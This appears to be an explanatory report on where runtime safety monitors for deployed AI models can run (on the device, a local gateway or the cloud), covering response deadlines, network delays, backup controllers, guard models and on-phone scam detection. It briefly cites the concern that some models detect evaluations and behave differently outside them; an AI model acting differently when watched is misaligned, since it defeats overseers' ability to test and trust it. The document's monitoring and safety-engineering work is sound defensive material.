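# Where to run safety monitoring for deployed AI models: on the device, at a local gateway or in the cloud

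## What a runtime safety monitor does and where it can run

A runtime safety monitor watches an AI model while it is in use and steps in when the model's behaviour, or the situation around it, becomes unsafe. The monitor can run on the same machine as the model, on a nearby computer that serves several machines, or in a distant data centre. Its location largely determines what it can observe, how soon it can act, and whether it keeps working when the network fails.

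Delivery robots are a good first example because some of their operators already run monitoring in more than one location. Avride has hundreds of robots on city pavements. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), written by the company's head of autonomous delivery, describes how it splits the monitoring between the robot and the cloud. Each robot drives on its onboard computer, which detects cyclists, wheelchairs and emergency vehicles and handles traffic lights unaided. Every few seconds, the robot also takes a camera snapshot, blurs faces and number plates, and sends the image to the cloud. There, a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, compares the scene with a written description of situations that call for care. When the model flags one, a human assistant gets an alert and can review the live feed.

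Running this robot's safety monitor in only one place would cause problems. The onboard software can recognise a police officer, but Avride relies on the larger model to interpret the whole scene and distinguish an officer walking home from one at an active crime scene. The larger model sees only a still picture every few seconds, and Avride does not let it steer because delays and lost connections would make that dangerous. The division is also partly due to the limits of 2026 hardware, and the company wants to move the large model onto the robot once models shrink and onboard chips improve. Nefedov calls the snapshot pipeline exceptionally accurate but gives no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many crime scenes it misses.

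### How monitoring differs from testing

A runtime monitor checks the cases a model meets in use, while testing before release covers only cases that somebody chose. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into everyday use, necessary because no test suite covers everything a model will meet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a model may give different outputs for the same input. Some models can also detect an evaluation, it notes, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside it.

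NIST's idea of monitoring is much broader than runtime safety monitoring. Rao and colleagues include any measurement of a system after deployment, and sort the field into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A yearly audit would count as monitoring in this sense, but a runtime monitor also has to lead to a response.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) compares monitoring with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system's mathematical model in advance. A monitor observes only one run, and only the part that has happened so far, so it has three possible verdicts on a rule. The verdict is "true" if every complete run compatible with its observations obeys the rule, "false" if every such run breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For a rule such as "never hit a pedestrian", the verdict will nearly always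 be "inconclusive", because a collision could still happen later.

Bollig then considers an error that the monitor cannot observe directly. In one system, a visible signal always appears two steps after the error, so the monitor can detect every error after a known delay. In another, the signal always appears eventually, but with no limit on the delay, so the monitor cannot guarantee detection before a safety deadline. In other systems, runs with and without the error produce the same observations, so no monitor limited to those observations can distinguish them, however much computing power it has. Moving a monitor changes which events it can observe, so moving it to a larger computer may make it less effective if fewer of the relevant events are visible from there.

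### Observe, judge, intervene, record

A monitor works in a loop that begins with observation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what a deployer can observe: the hardware, users' interactions, the model's inputs and outputs, its internal computations, and its chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers). A robot also provides readings from its position and motion sensors.

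Next the monitor has to judge what it observes, usually without knowing the right answer. If it could reliably tell the colour of every traffic light, the robot could use the monitor instead of the model. Naveed and colleagues point out that correct labels are often missing at runtime, so engineers fall back on proxies such as drift, a shift of the incoming data away from the training data. Proxies miss some dangerous cases and flag some safe ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore score a monitor on the dangerous cases it filters out, the dangerous cases it lets through and the safe cases it wrongly rejects. The third measure is needed because a monitor that stopped a robot at every shadow would score very well on the first two.

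The monitor may then intervene. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) separates passive monitors, which flag a violation and leave the system alone, from enforcing monitors, which anticipate incorrect behaviour and counter it before it happens. An enforcing monitor might block an output, apply the brakes or put the system into a fallback state, such as standing still or handing control to a person. A monitor can also escalate by sending a case it cannot settle to a larger model or a human reviewer. In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, Streeter (2026) describes two levels of urgency at Serve Robotics, another delivery company, where he is head of safety. If a robot's path is blocked, it flags the problem and a remote supervisor guides it out. If a robot detects an impact, it immediately escalates with supporting context, first to a supervisor and,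 if necessary, to an incident team that decides whether someone should fetch the robot.

Last, the monitor records its inputs and actions, which can serve as evidence after an accident. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports nine people hurt; The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* gives "up to nine", a figure from the bus operator, Tallinn Transport. The operator also alleged that the robot had left before the police came. Starship replied that telemetry, the data its robots send back, placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. The telemetry is useful evidence, though it comes from one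 of the parties to the dispute.

### Four jobs with one name

People use the word "monitoring" for at least four jobs, and much confusion about where a monitor belongs comes from treating them as one.

A monitor's most urgent job is to stop an imminent harm. It needs a view of the present scene and must act very quickly, within a time that depends on speed and stopping distance. Serve surrounds its learned driving software with a rule-based guardrail on the robot, and Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* also lists automatic emergency braking and fail-safe mechanical brakes. A monitor close to the hazard can still fail. Starship blamed the Tallinn misreading on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. A rule against crossing on red does not help if it relies on the same software that misread the signal's colour.

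Knowledge matters more than speed in judging ambiguous cases, such as Avride's police officer or fresh cement that looks like ordinary pavement. The robot can often slow down or wait while a larger model or a person checks the image, but only if something on board has detected a reason to wait or the regular snapshot happens to capture the scene in time.

Finding patterns across devices differs from other monitoring tasks because a fault may not be visible in any single device. On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago pavement. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said an error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. Rerouting is normal for a single robot, so a monitor could detect the fault only by observing several robots together. A central service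 could do this, and perhaps a computer at the station could too.

The fourth job is deciding on a correction, and the monitor mostly supplies evidence to the people who decide. After the Tallinn collision, Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Streeter says that Serve completes a root-cause analysis and makes any necessary mitigations before a robot involved in an incident returns to service. The cause may lie outside the model. When a Coco robot crashed at a bus shelter, the company said that no sensor had malfunctioned, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Coco told its remote operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looked, and gave them more training. A software update sent to every robot would not have corrected the operators' misunderstanding. A Serve robot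 also smashed through the glass of a Chicago shelter, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, but similar damage is weak evidence of a similar cause, and Serve opened its own investigation.

### Kinds of monitor

Monitors also differ in how they reach a judgement. A fixed rule compares a measurement with a preset limit, such as a top speed or the system's operating limits (the places, weather and tasks its makers designed it for). A detector of unfamiliar input measures how far incoming data are from the training data. A learned classifier is a second trained model that sorts scenes, outputs or the monitored model's internal signals into acceptable and suspect. A human reviewer judges the case, often with knowledge of the street or the patient that the software lacks.

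Dario and colleagues built software versions of the first three monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their rule checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation fall inside a defined approach cone. Their unfamiliar-input detector measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and rejects extreme values. The remaining monitor learns the range of internal values that accompany correct detections, then flags any detection whose values fall outside it.

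These monitors check for different things, and each has limits. A model can fail on a familiar image and succeed on a strange one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error. Engineers can verify and certify a fixed rule, but many hazards in an image are hard to write as rules. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that human reviewers cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale.

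### Edge, fog, mist and cloud

The terms for where computing takes place are confusing. NIST tried to clarify them in *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), which defines edge computing as the network layer that contains the end-devices and their users, with local computing on a sensor, a meter or some other connected device. Fog computing is a layered model whose nodes sit between those devices and centralised services. A fog node may be a gateway, router, server or virtual machine, and it can make local decisions on its own. Mist computing is a "lightweight and rudimentary" form of fog computing that runs on microcomputers and microcontrollers, even closer to the devices.

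For the cloud, the document refers to *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which describes on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain and release quickly with little effort from the provider.

Iorga and colleagues say that no consensus existed on the distinctions among fog, mist, edge and the related concept of cloudlets. An annex to the same document nevertheless describes people as "erroneously" confusing fog with edge, which is a strong word given that lack of consensus.

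People still use "edge" loosely, so a monitor that runs "at the edge" could be inside the robot or on a separate computer nearby. *Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (2026) uses "edge box" for a production-line computer that may run a control model, vision inspectors and a maintenance model together, though in NIST's terms this looks more like a fog node. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) counts running a model on "an edge device or server" as edge inference.

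A monitor on the device runs inside the machine that the model controls or serves, such as a robot, car or phone. A gateway is a local computer that serves several devices at one site, and the term covers most of what NIST calls fog. The cloud is a remote data centre. A mist node counts as part of the device if it is built into one, and as a gateway if several devices share it.

The monitor and the model can run in different places. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) proposes a hard-coded layer, with no AI in it, that checks every action before it is executed, whether a small language model on site or a large one in the cloud chose it. The layer would block a command that would overheat a boiler or swing a robotic arm outside its safe range. The proposal has been evaluated only conceptually, but separating the monitor from the model is sound.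 A cloud model can have a local monitor, and Avride's robots have a local model with a cloud monitor.

| Location | What it can observe | Computing power | Dependence on a network | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Full sensor data and, where the software exposes them, the model's inputs, internal values and outputs; little about other devices | Lowest; chip, memory and battery set the ceiling | None for its own checks; needs a link for updates and outside help | Usually the manufacturer for the software, the owner or operator for the hardware |
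| Gateway | Whatever several devices at one site send it, plus the local network and shared machines | Intermediate; varies from a small industrial computer to a server | Needs the local network; can keep working without the internet | The site's owner, a contractor or a group of organisations |
| Cloud | Snapshots, summaries and logs from the whole fleet, often delayed or incomplete | Highest; expands on demand | Complete; it receives nothing from a device that is offline | The cloud provider for the hardware, the fleet's operator for the monitoring software |

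The device row does not distinguish between software and hardware monitors. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a monitor in dedicated hardware, notes that a software detector can examine a model's behaviour in detail but is less isolated from the software stack it watches. If that stack freezes, the software detector may freeze too.

Control of the hardware can matter as much as its computing power. Iorga and colleagues say that a fog node can be private to one organisation, shared by a community or open to the public, and that in each case its owner and operator may be different parties. In the cloud, as Mell and Grance describe it, the customer does not manage the underlying infrastructure. A robot manufacturer that finds a fault in its monitor may be able to change the software on its own robots within an hour, but may need a factory's permission to change the gateway that works with them.

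## How response deadlines decide what must stay local

A monitor's response deadline is the longest time from the first sign of a hazard to a completed response that still prevents harm. A monitor that responds after the deadline does not prevent harm, even if it recognises every hazard, so the deadline can rule out a location before anyone compares the accuracy of local and remote monitors.

### The time budget

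Each step between the hazard and the response uses up part of the deadline, so the steps must satisfy this inequality:

sensing + inference + network round trip + queueing + actuation ≤ response deadline

Sensing is the time until the hazard appears in the data the monitor receives. A camera taking 30 pictures a second adds at most 33 ms. Avride's cloud monitor gets a snapshot only every few seconds, so this step can take seconds, and the monitor would miss fast hazards even if the network added no delay. Inference is the time the monitor needs to compute its judgement. Faster chips in a data centre can shorten it, but this helps only if they save more time than the network adds.

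A monitor on the device avoids the network round trip, which carries data to a remote monitor and brings the command back. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) collects measurements in which the radio link takes about 7 ms. Beyond that link, reaching a nearby edge server adds about 10 ms, and reaching a regional cloud adds about 36 ms. Under good conditions, the nearby server therefore saves only about 26 ms compared with the regional cloud.

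Queueing is time spent waiting for something busy, such as a congested link, a processor or a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, so a burst of requests could leave some cars waiting.

Actuation is the time that brakes, motors or valves need to carry out a command. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car driven remotely from about 150 km away over a dedicated 5G network. The network round trip averaged about 30 ms, but software and actuators brought the total to about 120 ms. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues measured an average delay of 202 ms from the car's camera to the operator's screen. The network round trip was 47 ms, so a faster network would have removed only a small part of that delay.

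### A car at 40 mph

A car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) covers 0.9 m in 50 ms, 3.6 m in 200 ms and 36 m in 2 s. Under hard braking, at 7 m/s², it needs about 23 m to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead of the car. Braking takes 23 m, which leaves 7 m, or 0.4 s of travel, for everything that happens before the brakes take hold. A response after 50 ms stops the car about 6 m short of the pedestrian, and one after 200 ms stops it about 3.5 m short. If the response takes 500 ms, the car is still moving at about 5 m/s (11 mph) when it reaches the pedestrian. If it takes 2 s, the car reaches the pedestrian at full speed, before braking begins.

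Half a second is a realistic delay for remote driving. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured the delay from camera to screen and the delay from the operator's control to the vehicle. With the vehicle parked, the median total was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G, excluding the operator's thinking time. Remote emergency braking would usually fail in this example, even when the network is performing well.

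The deadline also depends on how early the car detects the hazard. If a pedestrian is visible at 60 m, the car has about 2.1 s before the brakes must engage. Better sensors can therefore allow more time for a slower monitor, but they cannot help when someone steps out from behind a parked van.

### A person walking towards a machine

Factory engineers do the same calculation in reverse: they start from the machine's response time and work out how far away its safeguard must be. A light curtain, for example, must be far enough from the machine that the machine stops before a person walking through the curtain reaches it.

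*Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives the current formula for separation distance as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. S is the separation distance, K the speed of approach and T the overall response time. DDS allows for how far a hand or arm gets past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z adds a margin for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and normally 2 m/s for a reaching arm. The more familiar formula, S = (K × T) + C, where C is the allowance for reaching, comes from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced in November 2024.

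If a robot arm's local controller responds in 0.1 s and the arm then needs 0.3 s to stop, a walking person covers 0.64 m in that time, so the safeguard must be at least that far from the arm before adding the two allowances. If a remote server adds 0.5 s to the decision, the distance grows to 1.44 m. A design that had to tolerate a 2 s network delay would need 3.84 m around every arm. A factory could give up the floor space to use a remote monitor, but that would be expensive.

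Delay adds more to the required separation distance when the machine is mobile, because the 2024 formula for moving hazards also includes the machine's own travel. If a vehicle moves at 1 m/s, an extra half-second adds 0.8 m for the person's movement and at least 0.5 m for the vehicle's.

These distances suit factories better than streets, because the ISO standard covers only people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. A delivery robot that shares a pavement with children needs a more cautious value of K.

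### Why the slowest responses matter most

Pilz says that engineers measuring T on a machine use the highest of ten measurements. An average would be misleading because the person may arrive during the slowest response. Network engineers describe slow responses with percentiles. A 99th percentile of 200 ms means that 99 messages in 100 take 200 ms or less, so a monitor that makes ten checks a second would exceed 200 ms about once every ten seconds.

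Calculated delays can understate the problem. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) models a single-operator vehicle network with a central server. The modelled delay averages 17 to 29 ms, depending on traffic, and is 51 to 78 ms at the 99.99th percentile. Even 78 ms would fit easily within the car's 0.4 s.

Live networks perform much worse. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues drove loops around Minneapolis while streaming sensor data to a server in the same area. The average round trip was 37 ms, yet 29.2% of uncompressed frames from the front camera missed a 100 ms deadline. Compression cut the share to about 0.5%. If the late frames were evenly spread, there would be one about every seven seconds at 30 frames a second, which would be tolerable.

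However, late frames tend to come in clusters. When the link slows, new frames queue behind old ones, and each waits longer than the last to be sent. On one drive with three camera feeds, Fezeu and colleagues saw the delay rise from 0.1 s to 4 s during a drop in throughput, and such episodes could last more than 30 s. A car at 40 mph travels about 72 m in 4 s.

Weak coverage also causes long delays. *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (2026) tested connections from several places in Norway for 24 hours each. At a site with patchy coverage, the 99th percentile delay was about 660 ms to every cloud region tested. This suggests that the radio link was the bottleneck and that a closer data centre would have made little difference.

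Moving devices also have to switch between base stations, and a switch that the network records as successful can still interrupt the data. *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption* (Melo, Kadota and colleagues, 2026) analysed 547 traces from commercial 5G networks. At a height of 300 m, drones switched 14.6 times per kilometre, and an outage followed 16.9% of the switches, or roughly one outage for every 400 m of flight. The median outage lasted about 2.2 s. Switching less often is only a partial remedy, because the old link weakens as the drone flies on. One laboratory run that postponed the switch too long lost 43% of its test packets.

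Satellite links also drop out. For *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching*, Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026) drove about 500 km with a Starlink dish on the roof. A bridge could cut the connection for about a second, and throughput sometimes stayed low until the next scheduled satellite change, which happens every 15 seconds. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (2025) recorded 3,755 outages in three months, or about 40 a day.

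Robotaxi companies have disclosed little about their slowest responses. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures from seven companies in 2026. May Mobility reported an average one-way delay of 100 to 140 ms and a worst case of 500 ms. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 ms, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The companies reported these figures themselves, and May Mobility's worst case is hard to reconcile with multi-second delays on public networks unless it excludes outages.

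Latency percentiles don't limit how long a network outage can last. If missing a deadline could kill someone, the response has to work without the network, and the plan for a lost connection has to start from that local response.

### Deadlines in safety engineering

Carmakers already set deadlines for handling faults. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). The chipmaker Texas Instruments compares it to the "process safety time" in the industrial standard IEC 61508.

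Detection and reaction must both fit inside the interval. Suppose a steering fault can become dangerous after 100 ms and the chip tests for it every 60 ms. A fault that occurs just after one test can go unnoticed for almost 60 ms, which leaves about 40 ms for the reaction. A round trip to a remote server, which averaged 37 ms in the Minneapolis tests, would reduce that to about 3 ms.

The fault tolerant time interval starts when the fault occurs, even if nothing can detect it yet, whereas a response deadline starts at the first sign of the hazard. The interval also applies more naturally to a dead sensor than to a model that misreads an unusual street while every component works as designed. Its length may also be less exact than it looks. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs, but they rely on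 subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI-controlled robots published in July, proposes that designers state a deadline for every condition a monitor checks. They would also state the assumption behind the check, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response, and who is responsible for resolving the event. The framework has no legal force and sets no universal limits, but stating these details is useful because designers need to know how long a check may take before they can sensibly decide where to run it.

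According to the framework, an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. The safe response may be to put the load down first. That takes longer than cutting the power, so the monitor must detect the problem earlier. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for predictable execution on the robot for balance, braking, force control and collisions.

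### Harms that leave time for a remote response

Many harms take minutes or days to develop, so a remote monitor is fast enough to detect them. An overloaded power line heats up over minutes, so even the 660 ms delay in Norway would hardly affect a temperature warning. For robots, the July framework lists repeated replanning, a weakening grasp and more frequent human interventions as signs of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event counts as a failure. A monitor that checks for these signs once an hour could still detect them in time.

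Some fast systems can also wait safely. A phone can hold back a language model's finished answer until a remote monitor has checked it, and the main drawback is that the user waits longer. This only works before the answer appears on the screen or the model sends a payment. A robotaxi that has stopped because its software cannot interpret a road closure can usually wait for advice, unless it is on a railway crossing.

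The first three rows of the table follow from the framework and calculations above. The other rows give rough, order-of-magnitude estimates, because the true deadline depends on the device and its surroundings.

| Harm | Approximate deadline | What sets the deadline | Where the monitor can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot loses its balance or presses too hard on a person | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | The robot's mass, speed and force | Device |
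| Car at 40 mph hits a pedestrian first seen 30 m ahead | 0.4 s for the brakes to take hold; 3 s for the car to stop | Speed and braking distance | Device |
| Person walks into a machine from a safeguard 1 m away | 0.6 s, including the machine's stopping time | Walking speed and separation distance | Device, or a gateway with guaranteed timing |
| Language model gives dangerous instructions | Before the answer appears | Whether the software can hold the answer back | Any location, if the user can wait |
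| Stopped robotaxi blocks a road | Seconds to minutes | Traffic, emergency vehicles and the stopping place | Device detects the problem; a remote person can advise |
| Insulin pump gives slightly too much insulin | Minutes to hours | How quickly blood sugar falls | Device for dose limits; cloud for trends |
| Overloaded power line overheats | Minutes | Load, weather and the line's heat capacity | Gateway or cloud |
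| Sensor drifts or a gripper wears out | Days to weeks | Remaining safety margin | Cloud, with limits on the device |

Even when a harm develops slowly enough for a remote monitor to respond, the monitor must still detect the change and reach the device before the deadline, which could be difficult if the device is offline for a week. Slow harms can also end suddenly. Brakes may wear over months, giving a remote monitor plenty of time to order a repair, but if nobody acts, they may finally fail during a single emergency stop. The car then has only a fraction of a second to detect the weak braking and switch to a backup, so it needs a fast onboard check as well as the slow one in the cloud.

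## Monitors that run on the device

A monitor on the device needs no network, so it can meet the shortest deadlines. Engineers can trust it more when they can define exactly what counts as unsafe, as they can for a robot near a kerb, where speed and distance describe the danger. They usually can't do this for a camera image or a paragraph of text, so the monitor has to estimate whether the model is wrong.

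### A simple backup for an untrusted controller

Engineers can let unverified software control a machine if a simpler, verified controller can always take over in time. This design is called the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while a machine is running, and Lui Sha made the general case for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In aviation it is usually called run-time assurance, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers it for aircraft that contain complex functions.

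Suppose learned software drives a delivery robot towards a kerb at 2 m/s, its top speed. The engineers first define what must never happen, which here is a wheel going over the kerb. Then they write a backup controller that only brakes, in a straight line at 2 m/s². It stops the robot from top speed in 1 m.

Next they work out the safe region, which contains every combination of position and speed from which the backup can still stop the robot before the kerb. At 2 m/s, the region ends 1 m from the kerb. The switch between the two controllers has to act before the robot reaches that boundary, because switching takes time. If the switch checks the robot's position every 0.1 s and the brakes need another 0.1 s to take hold, the robot can travel 0.4 m before it starts to slow, so the switch must hand control to the backup 1.4 m from the kerb.

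The engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned software. If it regained control at exactly 1.4 m, the robot could switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, so the engineers might require 2 m of clearance first.

The main advantage is that the safety proof covers only the backup, the switch and the measurements they use. The learned software can be enormous, and its makers can replace it without repeating the proof. But the proof holds only when its assumptions are true. On wet leaves the robot might brake at 1 m/s², which doubles its stopping distance to 2 m and makes the 1.4 m threshold too short. Engineers can assume the worst surface everywhere, though the robot will then brake far more often than it needs to.

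Simplex also needs a backup that is safe to switch to wherever the robot is, and a way to measure the danger without relying on the untrusted software. A distance sensor can detect a kerb, but no comparably simple instrument can determine whether a patch of grey in an image is a runway, so engineers use a neural network for that.

### Detecting unfamiliar input and uncertainty

Dario and colleagues built an unfamiliar-input detector for a landing aircraft. In flight, it measures four properties of each image and rejects the image if any of them falls outside set limits. To set the limits, they fit a statistical curve to each property across the training images and cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.

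Four independent checks that each rejected 1% of familiar images would together reject about 4%, but the detector rejected 19% of test images of new runways. A threshold that looks strict on the training data can give a quite different rejection rate at airports the designers did not sample. The method also detects only changes in appearance. A lorry parked on the runway might leave the brightness of the image almost unchanged, and detecting it would take a second network that interprets the scene, which needs more computing power.

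Uncertainty monitors examine the model's response to the input. The one that needs the least computing power uses the confidence score that many models attach to their answers and rejects any answer that scores below a threshold, but neural networks can give wrong answers high scores. An ensemble runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement as a warning. Five models need about five times the computing power of one, which a small robot may not have. Another method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples that the model did not train on to calculate a margin of error, such as a border around the predicted runway wide enough to contain the real one in 95% of the examples. The 95% rate applies to new images only if they resemble those examples.

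The internal-values monitor in the landing study sets its limits by grouping the last-layer values of correct runway detections in the training images and drawing a box around each group. Checking whether a new detection falls inside a box adds little work because the model has already computed the values.

### What the landing comparison found

In a comparison published in April 2026, Dario and colleagues trained a small runway detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images when its predicted outline had to match the runway closely.

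The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal-values monitor | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
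| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each one caught errors that the others missed. However, the model is wrong about 20% of the time, so a monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in about 20% of its rejections. On ordinary images the first two monitors barely beat that rate, and only the internal-values monitor did clearly better.

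That assessment is a little unfair, because the rule is meant to enforce the operating limits. It rejects an image taken outside the approach cone even when the model's output is correct. Images from outside the cone are common in this dataset. They made up 36% of the original training images, and Dario and colleagues removed them before training.

The second experiment added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the images, and the ranking changed. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input detector rejected every image, while the internal-values monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. In the heaviest fog, however, the unfamiliar-input detector rejected about 95% of images, although the model was still right about 71% of the time. Under a moderate "frosted" blur, the model failed on 38.6% of images and the same detector caught errors on only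 6%.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with this many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use. Their monitors are deliberately simple and judge each image alone. A landing aircraft takes many images in a row, so a real system could ignore a single odd frame, although errors in neighbouring frames probably tend to occur together.

### Guard models on phones

The monitor for a language model is usually another language model, because text has no simple measure of safety like a moving machine's stopping distance. A guard model is a small language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It checks the user's request, the reply or both against a list of prohibited subjects, such as self-harm or weapons. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the app can withhold the reply.

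On a phone, the guard competes with the main model for memory. A guard with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.5 GB if the parameters are rounded to 4 bits. Meta used rounding and pruning to shrink Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, released in 2024, to about 440 MB. In Meta's tests on an ordinary Android phone processor, the verdict took up to 2.5 s to begin. Meta found the model about as accurate as the uncompressed one-billion-parameter version, which is a modest standard, since a data centre can run guards many times larger.

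A 2.5 s wait is tolerable if the app checks a finished reply once. It is much more awkward if the app shows the reply as the model writes it, because the guard would have to check each sentence before the app displays it.

### Singapore's scam detector

A phone may be the only place where a monitor can read the relevant text. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so services that carry them cannot read them. Singapore's Acting Minister for Manpower, Jasmin Lau, said this encryption protects privacy but also keeps outsiders from noticing a suspicious conversation in time to warn the victim, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026).

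On 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind and Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) announced a scam detector that runs on Android phones. Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs* describes its two stages. A program that uses little of the phone's power first screens incoming messages for suspicious signs. If it finds any, a specialised version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, reads a larger part of the conversation and looks for manipulation. A fake recruiter might chat normally for days before asking for an "application fee", so the early messages alone would not reveal the scam.

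GovTech released the detector on 4 November as a test version of an app called AntiScam Pango. According to The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026), the app checks WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages. It warns the user and explains why, but does not block or delete anything.

The app analyzes messages on the phone, without needing an internet connection, according to Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*. Messages leave the phone only if the user reports them. An optional setting, off by default, sends general information about the scam patterns the app detects, without the messages themselves.

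Even on the phone, the app can read less than its user can. It reads the preview text in notifications and cannot open the messaging apps. Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* warns that the app may not scan a muted chat, or a message that arrives while the user is already reading the conversation. The second gap could be serious, since a victim who is actively messaging a scammer probably has the chat open. The user's own replies don't normally produce notifications either, so the app probably reads only one side of the conversation.

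Nobody outside the project can tell how accurate the detector is. Clubic noted in October that Google had given no detailed figures on effectiveness or false alerts, and that it was unclear how early in a scam the warning would come. The launch report in The Straits Times gives no figures either. *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*, also in The Straits Times, reports that Google had tested the model on synthetic conversations written to reflect local speech, but doesn't give the results. Pango's help page says only that the AI will sometimes be wrong "in both directions".

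The false-alert rate matters a lot because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 9 scams and about 100 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Predicting when a language model will turn harmful

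Pango monitors messages from people, but a phone's own language model can also produce harmful output. Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, think they can predict when this will happen. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, they treat the model's next output as a contest between a good answer and a bad one.

Language models represent text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the dot product of two vectors measures how strongly they align. Johnson and Huo take six phrases that express the good answer and average their vectors to get B. They do the same for the bad answer to get D. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the vectors for the conversation so far, the formula gives n\*, the number of good outputs before the first bad one:

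n\* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

The result is rounded up, with a minimum of zero. T controls how strongly the model favours the closest matches when it weighs earlier text. The top line measures how far the conversation so far favours the good answer. The bottom line measures how far each good output shifts the model towards the bad one, which can happen if the two are close together in the model's internal map. If the top line is negative and the bottom line positive, the model starts giving bad answers at once. If the bottom line is negative, each good answer makes further good answers more likely, and the model can keep giving them.

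The content of a conversation can therefore change the prediction. In Johnson and Huo's example, a question lies at (0.4, −0.3), a good answer at (0.8, 0) and a bad one at (0.9, 0.5). Two other remarks are placed between two copies of the question. With T set to 1, the formula predicts one good output before the turn if both remarks lie at (0.2, 0.2), in the direction of the bad answer, and four if both lie at (−0.2, −0.2).

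As a monitor, the formula would add very little computation, only a few dot products at each step the model runs. But it needs access to the model's internal values, so it suits openly available models better than closed ones.

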